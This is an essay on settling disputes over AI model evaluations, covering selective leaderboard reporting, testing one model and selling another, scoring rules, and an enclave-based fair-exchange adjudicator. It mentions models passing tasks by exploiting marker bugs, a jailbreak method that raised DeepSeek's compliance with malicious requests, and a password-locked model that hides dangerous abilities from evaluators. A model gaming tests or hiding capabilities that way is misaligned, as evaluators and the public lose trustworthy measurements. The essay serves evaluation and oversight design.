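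### Disputes that a missing record would settle

Even a perfect attestation would help with only some disputes about evaluations. In a few of them, the answer is in a file that only one side has.

Selective reporting is the clearest example. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Trask and colleagues cite 2025 research that found one leading developer privately tested 27 variants of a model there and then published the top scorer.

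Even if all 27 scores were measured correctly, selecting the highest overstates how good that variant is. Suppose the variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average. Readers would need the other 26 scores to correct for this.

Attestations do not prevent this, because a developer could hold 27 genuine ones and show only the best. A fair exchange protocol also cannot obtain the other scores unless the developer had promised them. The developer and the evaluator would have to register each test before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, and agree that every registered test must have a result. A missing score would then be visible, and the evaluator could complain about it.

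Sometimes the missing record is one that would show whether the tested model is the one customers use. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the same leaderboard with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the one the public could download. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made this clearer. It then added the public version, which ranked far lower.

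Comparing hashes of the two models' weights would have answered this question without revealing either model. A product also includes filters and standing instructions that can change its answers, so the comparison has to cover those too. The comparison is harder when the developer keeps the weights and runs the product on its own servers, because a hash it supplies may not match what the servers are running. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that an enclave runs the same code and weights during the evaluation as during deployment or training. Customers' requests would then have to go through enclaves too.

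AVERI could test the model that Google supplied, but none of the seven steps in the 2026 pilot compared it with the model customers use. AVERI therefore had to rely on Google's claim that the two were the same.

### Disputes in which both sides have the facts

Many of the best-known arguments are about what a result means. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model has to repair real software, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI released it in 2024, after human programmers had screened the problems, and in 2026 audited both it and the newer SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder describes the findings on SWE-bench Verified in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

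OpenAI looked at 138 problems that models often failed to solve. In at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, the tests could reject a correct solution, which could make scores too low. These problems make up roughly one-sixth of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which could make their scores too high.

The questions and tests were public, so nobody had to hand anything over for this audit. Programmers had to decide whether a rejected repair was correct, and the programmers of 2024 had evidently missed many faults. The choice of problems also mattered, because an audit of failures is good at finding tests that are too strict but misses most of those that are too lenient, since a model that benefits from a lenient test has not failed. A developer that audits only its own failures will therefore tend to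 find reasons to raise its score.

In a double-blind test, the developer could not carry out such an audit because it would not know which questions the model failed. Somebody would first have to give it the disputed questions and responses, or show them to an expert both sides trusted. An arbiter could make sure this handover was fair, but the expert would still have to decide whether a question was faulty. Once the developer had seen a question, the institute could not safely use it again.

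In September 2026, the testing set-up caused a disagreement over results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), published on 3 September, gave two scores for OpenAI's new model. They differed because of the harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and manages what it remembers between moves. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that does not favour any company, and 99.9% with a harness that had memory-management features OpenAI had designed.

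OpenAI said that its model had "saturated" the benchmark, while the foundation treated 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. Neither side accused the other of hiding or inventing a score. The standard harness is fairer for ranking models, but the higher score is more relevant to whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because an attacker would use whatever harness worked best. A developer and an institute could avoid this dispute by naming the harness in their agreement, although the developer of a dangerous model would then have a reason to insist on a weak harness.

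Different scoring rules can likewise produce different figures from the same results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring the model's attempts, and cautioned that the figures were not robust.

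The scoring rule can change an evaluation's result considerably. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 as intended, fails 30, and passes the other 20 by exploiting a bug in the marking program. Its success rate is 50% if the evaluator counts the 20 as failures, 70% if it counts them as successes, and 62.5% if it leaves them out. The first figure suits a customer who wants tasks done as intended, but someone worried about a model's ability to get round obstacles might not want to count the 20 as failures.

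Publishing all the figures, as METR did, works well when readers only want to understand the model, but not when a rule attaches consequences to one number. If a treaty required extra safeguards above 60%, the developer would argue for the first figure and a worried neighbour for either of the others. A judge could check the disputed steps and confirm that each side had calculated its figure correctly, but would still have to decide which method of calculation the treaty meant.

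MLCommons warns that AILuminate results can differ considerably from a model's actual behaviour, partly because the benchmark can include only a few of the endless possible questions, and partly because automatic markers have to apply subjective criteria. Two honest evaluators could therefore put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold without either making an error, so rerunning their calculations would not reveal one.

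### Governments testing foreign models

Disagreements of both types can arise over a single report when a government tests a foreign model. At the end of September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated what it considered inaccurate or misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones.

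The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had found no spyware or hidden backdoors and that the report was political. Both men could accept the 94% figure and still disagree about what it meant. A person who downloads a model can often remove its safeguards, so weak safeguards may matter less in a downloadable model than in a chatbot on a company's servers. But a business that builds a product on the model without adding safeguards passes the weakness on to its customers.

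DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can repeat the public benchmarks without help from either side. CAISI also used private benchmarks, and DeepSeek could not check those results without the questions. In this case the evaluator has the missing item. But the two had no agreement about the tests, so DeepSeek had no promise to enforce.

Scher and Thiergart identify three main difficulties for countries that want to test each other's models: making sure the test uses the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing a test that measures what it should. Hashes, enclaves and fair exchange can help with the first two. Scher and Thiergart warn that even if the technical problems are solved, tests may be unable to measure many important properties, because the science of evaluation is still young.

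The count of misleading political claims is an extreme case because it depends on which statements about Taiwan or Xinjiang are inaccurate, and the US and Chinese governments would disagree about that. Even if an adjudicator gave both governments CAISI's questions and DeepSeek's responses, they would still get different totals.

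## How an adjudicator for model evaluations could work, step by step

The 1998 protocol, combined with an enclave, could ensure that either both sides receive a score or neither does. This is a smaller task than deciding which statements about Taiwan are accurate, which no protocol can do. Nobody has built the design below, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

The main obstacle is that the host could switch off the enclave after one side has received the score and before the other has. The design avoids this by having the enclave finish all its work before anyone can read the score.

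### Locking the score with two numbers

The developer and the institute start by signing an agreement. It contains hashes of the model's weights and of the questions, and it specifies the marking program, the harness, the host, the adjudicator and the date by which they expect a result. The evaluation then has six steps:

1. The developer picks a large random number $a$, and the institute picks another, $b$. Each uploads its number to the enclave along with its secret files.
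2. The enclave runs the model on the questions and computes the score.
3. The enclave derives a key from $a$ and $b$ together and encrypts the score with it. It sends this locked score to both parties, with an attestation that covers its software, the hashes of the weights, the questions and the locked score, and the public values $g^a$ and $g^b$.
4. Each party checks its copy against the attestation. The enclave deletes the files and shuts down.
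5. The parties exchange $a$ and $b$ using the 1998 protocol.
6. Each party derives the key from the two numbers and reads the score.

Suppose the key is the sum of $a$ and $b$, with all sums taken as remainders after division by 1,000. The developer picks 640 and the institute picks 275, so the key is 915. Adding a score of 52 gives a locked score of 967. The developer can subtract its own 640 to get 327, but any score is still possible until it knows the institute's number. A real system would use much longer numbers and hash them together instead of adding them.

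In step 5, the parties first swap copies of $a$ and $b$ encrypted for the adjudicator, each with a proof of its contents. They then swap the numbers themselves. The developer goes first in both swaps. The attestation contains $g^a$, so the developer cannot enter 640 into the enclave and later promise 641.

Cachin and Camenisch proposed a similar design in 2000, using a slow joint computation instead of an enclave. *Fair Marketplace for Secure Outsourced Computations* (2018) describes an enclave-based market that also delivers a result and its key separately. If the payment goes unclaimed, the buyer holds an encrypted output that it cannot read.

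A public ledger could replace the adjudicator. According to *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), Choudhuri and colleagues achieved complete fairness by combining enclaves with a ledger, but the ledger has to store the inputs, the outputs and the state of the computation. Even if this data were encrypted, few governments would want a permanent public trace of every test.

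Asokan and colleagues also mention a more efficient substitute for the proofs in step 5, in which a third party certifies the encrypted numbers in advance. The enclave could do this, since it has both numbers. But the proofs take only a few kilobytes, and keeping them means relying on the enclave for one less thing.

The procedure already depends heavily on the enclave's attestation. A host that had stolen an attestation key, as in the attacks of 2025, could impersonate the enclave and read both numbers, the questions and the score. The adjudicator could not reverse that disclosure by ruling on the exchange.

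### Five failures

The table assumes that the developer hosts the enclave and goes first in the exchange. Only the developer knows the secret $r$, which is used to compute the exchange's reference number.

| Failure | Complaint | Evidence | Ruling | What the adjudicator learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host shuts down the enclave before it has a score | No result by the agreed date | The signed agreement and any attestation from the launch | Nothing to release, so a rerun, the use of stored inputs, or a finding | That the test took place, and its terms |
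| Only the developer gets the locked score | Request for a copy | The signed agreement and the attestation from the launch | The host must send a copy by a set date; otherwise as above | That the test took place, and its terms |
| The institute goes silent after receiving $a$ | The developer asks to resolve | The encrypted copy of $b$, and $r$ | The adjudicator decrypts the copy, and the developer recovers $b$ | Random masks |
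| The developer receives the encrypted copy of $b$ but claims it never came | The developer asks to abort | $r$ and $g^b$ | Cancelled, unless the institute has already resolved, in which case the developer gets $b$ | $g^b$, and also $b$ if the institute complains |
| The adjudicator does not answer | Any of the above | The unanswered request, with its hash stored elsewhere on the same day | None until the adjudicator returns, when it takes requests in order of arrival | Nothing new |

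A complaint about the exchange gives the adjudicator at most one of the two numbers. The adjudicator would need both numbers and a copy of the locked score to read the score. It never receives the weights, the questions or the model's responses.

The developer gains nothing by holding back the institute's copy of the locked score, because the institute won't start exchanging numbers until it has checked that copy. The institute might falsely claim that its copy never arrived, but the adjudicator doesn't have to find out who is telling the truth, since a second copy of a locked file does no harm. The enclave can also encrypt each copy with its recipient's public key, so that the adjudicator can pass on a copy without being able to read it, even if it later obtains both numbers.

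The false abort is harder to deal with. The ruling is fair by the definition used throughout, because both sides end up with a file that neither can open. But the institute doesn't get the score it wanted, and it cannot prove that it sent its encrypted number. The developer cancels without seeing the score, but it may have run similar tests of its own and expect a bad result.

The false abort also allows the kind of leak that Shmatikov and Mitchell found in the 1999 protocol. The institute hands over $b$ when it asks the adjudicator to resolve, and someone at the adjudicator could pass $b$ to the developer. The institute can avoid most of this risk by asking whether the exchange is still open before it hands over $b$.

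If the adjudicator is unreachable, the developer bears the risk, because it sends its number first. If it sends $a$ on the day a cyberattack shuts the adjudicator down for ten days, the institute can read the score immediately, but the developer may have to wait until the adjudicator is back. To reduce this risk, the adjudicator could publish a signed notice each morning confirming that it is open, and the parties could refuse to start without that day's notice. The notice wouldn't reveal who was running a test. It wouldn't help if the attack came during an exchange, but a 20-minute exchange leaves little time for that.

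### When there is no score to release

The adjudicator can supply a missing number, but not a score that the enclave never computed. If the host switches off the machine before the enclave computes the score, the adjudicator has to order a rerun, use inputs that the parties stored beforehand, or issue a finding.

A rerun is the simplest remedy. Nobody saw a score the first time, so neither side gets a second try at a better one. But if the developer hosts the rerun too, it can switch off the enclave again. The parties could instead hold the rerun in a "neutral mutually verified data center", which Harack, Trager and colleagues describe in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A third country or an international institution would control the center. Both sides would inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed.

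Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, although some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They also expect that each side might want the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory on its own if the building is attacked. That right would be another off switch, which either side could use, and the data centre would at least need to record who used it.

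With escrow, each side stores an encrypted copy of its files before the test, so that a rerun needs no further help from either. The file sizes are manageable: a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The decryption key is the harder problem, because the developer can again refuse to cooperate if it keeps the key, and the adjudicator effectively holds the weights if it has the key instead.

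The data centre could store the encrypted files while the adjudicator holds the keys and releases them only to an enclave whose attestation it has checked. A thief would then need to break into both. A thief might instead copy the encrypted weights and wait for a quantum computer that can decrypt them, though Harack and colleagues note that quantum-resistant encryption is already available. Escrow still exposes the files from every test to some risk in order to settle the few that fail, so it makes sense only for tests whose results a government must have.

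A finding requires the least access. The adjudicator states that the test began, that no result exists and who hosted the enclave, but need not say why the enclave stopped. The only penalty may be embarrassment. Harack and colleagues rely on a similar effect when a party refuses a plainly harmless check, because its peers may conclude that it is breaking the agreement.

To find out whether the shutdown was deliberate, somebody has to look at the host's records. For challenges that automated checks cannot settle, Harack and colleagues suggest human assessors who would work inside the neutral data centre and report one bit, yes or no, for each judgement. One way they suggest to send the bit is a flag visible from far outside the building. Because an assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, an assessor might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or leading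 AI company. In extreme cases, assessors might spend years living and working at an isolated site. That could be worthwhile if an important treaty were about to collapse, but it would be excessive for investigating a server crash.

The parties also have to agree on how to treat a missing score. If it counts as a fail, the developer has no reason to stop the enclave, but an institute whose government wants to hold back a rival's model could cause a fail by refusing to exchange numbers. If a missing score has no consequences, a developer can stop every test it expects to go badly.

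An automatic rerun treats the two sides more evenly. For the rerun, both sides could give their numbers to the adjudicator before the enclave starts, so that neither could cancel once a score existed. The adjudicator would in effect become an online third party for that one test. If a party still refused to take part, the adjudicator would issue a finding that it had refused.

### What an institute's patience costs

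Chadha and colleagues proved that a patient party in a fair, timely and optimistic exchange must at some point leave the other in control. To see how long this could last, suppose both sides receive the locked score at 15:00 on a Monday.

| Time | What happens | Who can determine the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | Both sides hold the locked score | Either can walk away |
| 15:05 | The developer sends its encrypted copy of $a$ | The institute can complete the exchange through the adjudicator, and the developer can cancel |
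| 15:10 | The institute sends its encrypted copy of $b$ | The developer can complete or cancel, and the institute can complete through the adjudicator |
| 15:15 | The developer sends $a$ | The institute can read the score, and the developer can get $b$ through the adjudicator |
| 15:20 | The institute sends $b$ | Both can read the score |

A dishonest developer sends nothing at 15:15. From 15:10 it can choose either outcome until the institute's request to resolve reaches the adjudicator. If the institute waits a week before complaining, and its request takes up to two hours to arrive, the developer can decide as late as 17:10 on the following Monday.

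This delay can be worth a lot of money to the developer. Suppose it would gain $10 million from a published pass and lose $20 million from a published fail, and thinks it has a 70% chance of passing. Completing the exchange on Monday is worth $1 million to it on average. But if it can wait until Thursday, when its own tests will show the score for certain, it completes the exchange only when it has passed, and its average gain rises to $7 million. The delay is therefore worth $6 million to it. It also skews the public record, because 100 such tests would produce about 70 passes, 30 cancellations and no fails.

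The institute can wait less time before complaining, but then some of its complaints will be about developers who are merely slow. Suppose it runs 50 tests a year, and honest developers reply within an hour 80% of the time, within a day 98% of the time and within a week 99.9% of the time.

| The institute waits | The developer's choice lasts up to | Needless complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 10 a year |
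| 1 day | 26 hours | 1 a year |
| 1 week | 7 days and 2 hours | 1 in 20 years |

A needless complaint does little harm. The adjudicator receives a random number from the institute, and both sides get their score. Ten such complaints a year would be little work for the adjudicator, so the institute should wait only an hour before complaining. Reversing the roles would not help, because a patient party is at a disadvantage in either role.

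The developer can also gain time by receiving the locked score at 15:00 and waiting until Thursday to start the exchange. The institute isn't committed to anything in the meantime, but the developer can finish its own tests before deciding. The agreement therefore needs a deadline for starting the exchange, after which the rerun becomes automatic.

### Evidence that convinces the wrong people

The attestation that makes a complaint credible to the adjudicator would also convince any outsider while one party still controls the outcome, which conflicts with abuse-freeness.

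Suppose that at 15:10 the developer's government shows an ally the attestation and the agreement that the institute signed. The ally can see that a foreign institute has tested the model and that a locked score exists. The ally can also check that the attestation is recent, if the developer lets it choose the random number that shows freshness in the design by Trask and colleagues.

The ally may be deciding that week whether to buy the model for its hospitals. The developer's government can point out that a rival's own institute has tested the model, and offer to unlock the score if the ally agrees not to run a separate test. If the ally agrees to buy the model without seeing the score, the developer can cancel the exchange, and nobody will see the score.

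The institute's government could use the same evidence against the developer. It could show other countries that the model is undergoing a safety test that has no result yet, ask them to postpone their purchases until there is one, and then have the institute stall. Neither government has to forge anything or reveal a secret file.

The parties could prevent much of this by splitting the evidence. The part that anyone can check would show only that a genuine chip is running the agreed software. The enclave would send the rest, including the hashes and public values, to each party over a private channel. It would attach a check code computed from a secret key shared only with that party. Like a private contract signature, the code would convince only its recipient. The parties could use private contract signatures for the agreement as well.

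The adjudicator still needs proper evidence when a test produces no score. The enclave can sign a full report at launch, encrypt it for the adjudicator and give each party a copy. The parties can't open the copy, so they can't use it to persuade an ally, but they can attach it to a complaint. Ordinary requests to abort or resolve don't need an attestation.

The public would have little reason to trust a score backed only by secret evidence, so the enclave can put a full public attestation inside the locked file, next to the score. Whoever unlocks the score can then also publish the proof that it is genuine. Abuse-freeness is no longer needed at that point, because when one side can read the score, the other can get it too, and nobody can cancel.

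The split does not stop a developer that lets an official from the allied country hold the secret key. The same trick defeats private contract signatures.

### Who holds the adjudicator's key

The adjudicator's private key opens the encrypted numbers and the sealed reports. Someone who stole it could not read any weights or questions unless the parties had also chosen escrow. To read any score, the thief would also need intercepted messages and a locked file. A dishonest key holder is a greater danger, because they could complete the exchange for one side only.

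Harack and colleagues compare three ways to control a related system that issues the licences AI chips need to operate. The country under inspection can run it, the inspecting country can run it, or several parties can share control. The first option can work for chip licences if the inspecting country sees every licence. It cannot work for an adjudicator's key, because a developer with the key could open the institute's encrypted number as soon as it arrived and then stop replying. An institute with the key could do the same to the developer.

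| Who holds the key | Who can block a ruling | Who can give one side an unfair win |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or the institute | The holder | The holder |
| The developer and the institute, with half each | Either | Neither alone |
| One neutral body | That body | That body |
| Five neutral bodies, all needed | Any one | All five together |
| Five neutral bodies, any three needed | Any three | Any three |

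If the developer and the institute each held half of the key, there would effectively be no adjudicator, because a cheated party would need the cheater's help to open anything. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the same problem if its Executive Council held the key, because the United States and China could each block a ruling.

A single neutral body would be quick, but everyone would know whom to bribe or attack. If five bodies hold shares of the key and all must agree, someone would have to bribe all five, but each has a veto. Harack and colleagues point out that under this rule, destroying one share disables the whole system. Even without an attack, if each body is reachable on 95% of days, independently of the others, all five are reachable on only 77% of days, while at least three are reachable on 99.9%.

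Requiring any three of the five is the best of these choices. The developer's government and the institute's government could nominate two bodies each and choose the fifth together. Neither side's two nominees could then open a number alone or block a ruling that the other three supported. The five would have to agree on one shared record of complaints before any of them acted, because answering separately would bring back the unfairness that Küpçü and Lysyanskaya found with several arbiters.

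The holders could also use the key at a formal ceremony, like the ones Harack and colleagues mention that protect the internet's domain name system. Gathering people from five countries might take days, but the delay would not give the developer more time to choose. The developer's choice ends when the adjudicator records the institute's request, which can happen within minutes, even if the holders don't use the key until the ceremony.

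### Complaints alone, or routine access as well?

An adjudicator that acts only on complaints will miss cheating that nobody notices. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model whose dangerous abilities stay hidden unless the user enters a password. The enclave would run the right weights, the attestation would be genuine and both sides would receive the same low score, so the institute would have no reason to complain.

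The institute can also cheat without being noticed. Harack and colleagues describe an evaluator that uses secret questions to test whether a model recognises a particular military camouflage pattern. The answers could reveal a weakness in the other country's defences. In a double-blind test, the developer would not know that anything was wrong.

For reasons like these, some proposals rely heavily on routine access. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to AI chips. American and Chinese auditors would work inside selected high-risk organisations, and officials from the two countries would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that this access could leak sensitive information, but think the risk of a secret project is worse. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that extra access can often make up for technology that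 isn't ready. They note that outside evaluations now depend almost entirely on trusting developers not to act as adversaries, and they suggest, among other remedies, that international inspectors watch the tests.

Watching the tests might not expose a password, because the inspectors would see the same harmless answers as the institute. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled people with full access to the model would find the hidden abilities, unless they had the time and resources to try the developer's training method on other data. Scher and Thiergart say that for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out everything the model can do. Routine access would have to include the model's training to be of much use here, which is far more intrusive than access to its evaluation.

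Routine checks are more promising against a developer that tests one model and sells another. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so comparing hashes would raise many false alarms. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-proof records that could show whether the released model is the tested one with only small changes. Evaluators can also repeat a test through the interface that customers use, which requires very little access. Suppose the tested model complied with 10% of harmful requests and the released model complies with 30%. If the institute sends the released model 100 spare questions, it should see about 30 harmful answers instead of 10. Chance alone would typically move these counts by only 3 to 5. The test would reveal the spare questions to the developer, but not the secret set.

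The advantage of inspecting records only after a complaint is that fewer people see fewer secrets. If two of 50 tests a year end in a dispute about a missing score, inspectors might need to see records from only those two, while routine access would cover all 50. This may also make it easier for governments to agree. Harack and colleagues expect countries under inspection to prefer arrangements with barriers that protect their most valuable secrets, and the countries checking on them to prefer to look for themselves. Some companies accept close inspection if they control the conditions. Microsoft and Huawei, for example, let governments examine their source code in secure rooms. Inspecting a model's weights is riskier, however, because an inspector who copies them has the model, whereas a government can look at source code for years without being able to take the product away.

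Routine access adds almost nothing to checks on score delivery, because a party that doesn't receive its score will notice and can complain. The institute can check for substituted models with spare questions, without showing anyone the weights. Hidden abilities and spying questions are harder to check for. For these, the parties could open a small share of tests to neutral assessors, who would examine the developer's model and the institute's questions in the neutral data centre. If the share were 10%, they would examine five of the 50 tests each year. An enclave could pick those tests by a fair coin toss after both sides had committed to their files, so neither side could prepare a clean version for inspection.
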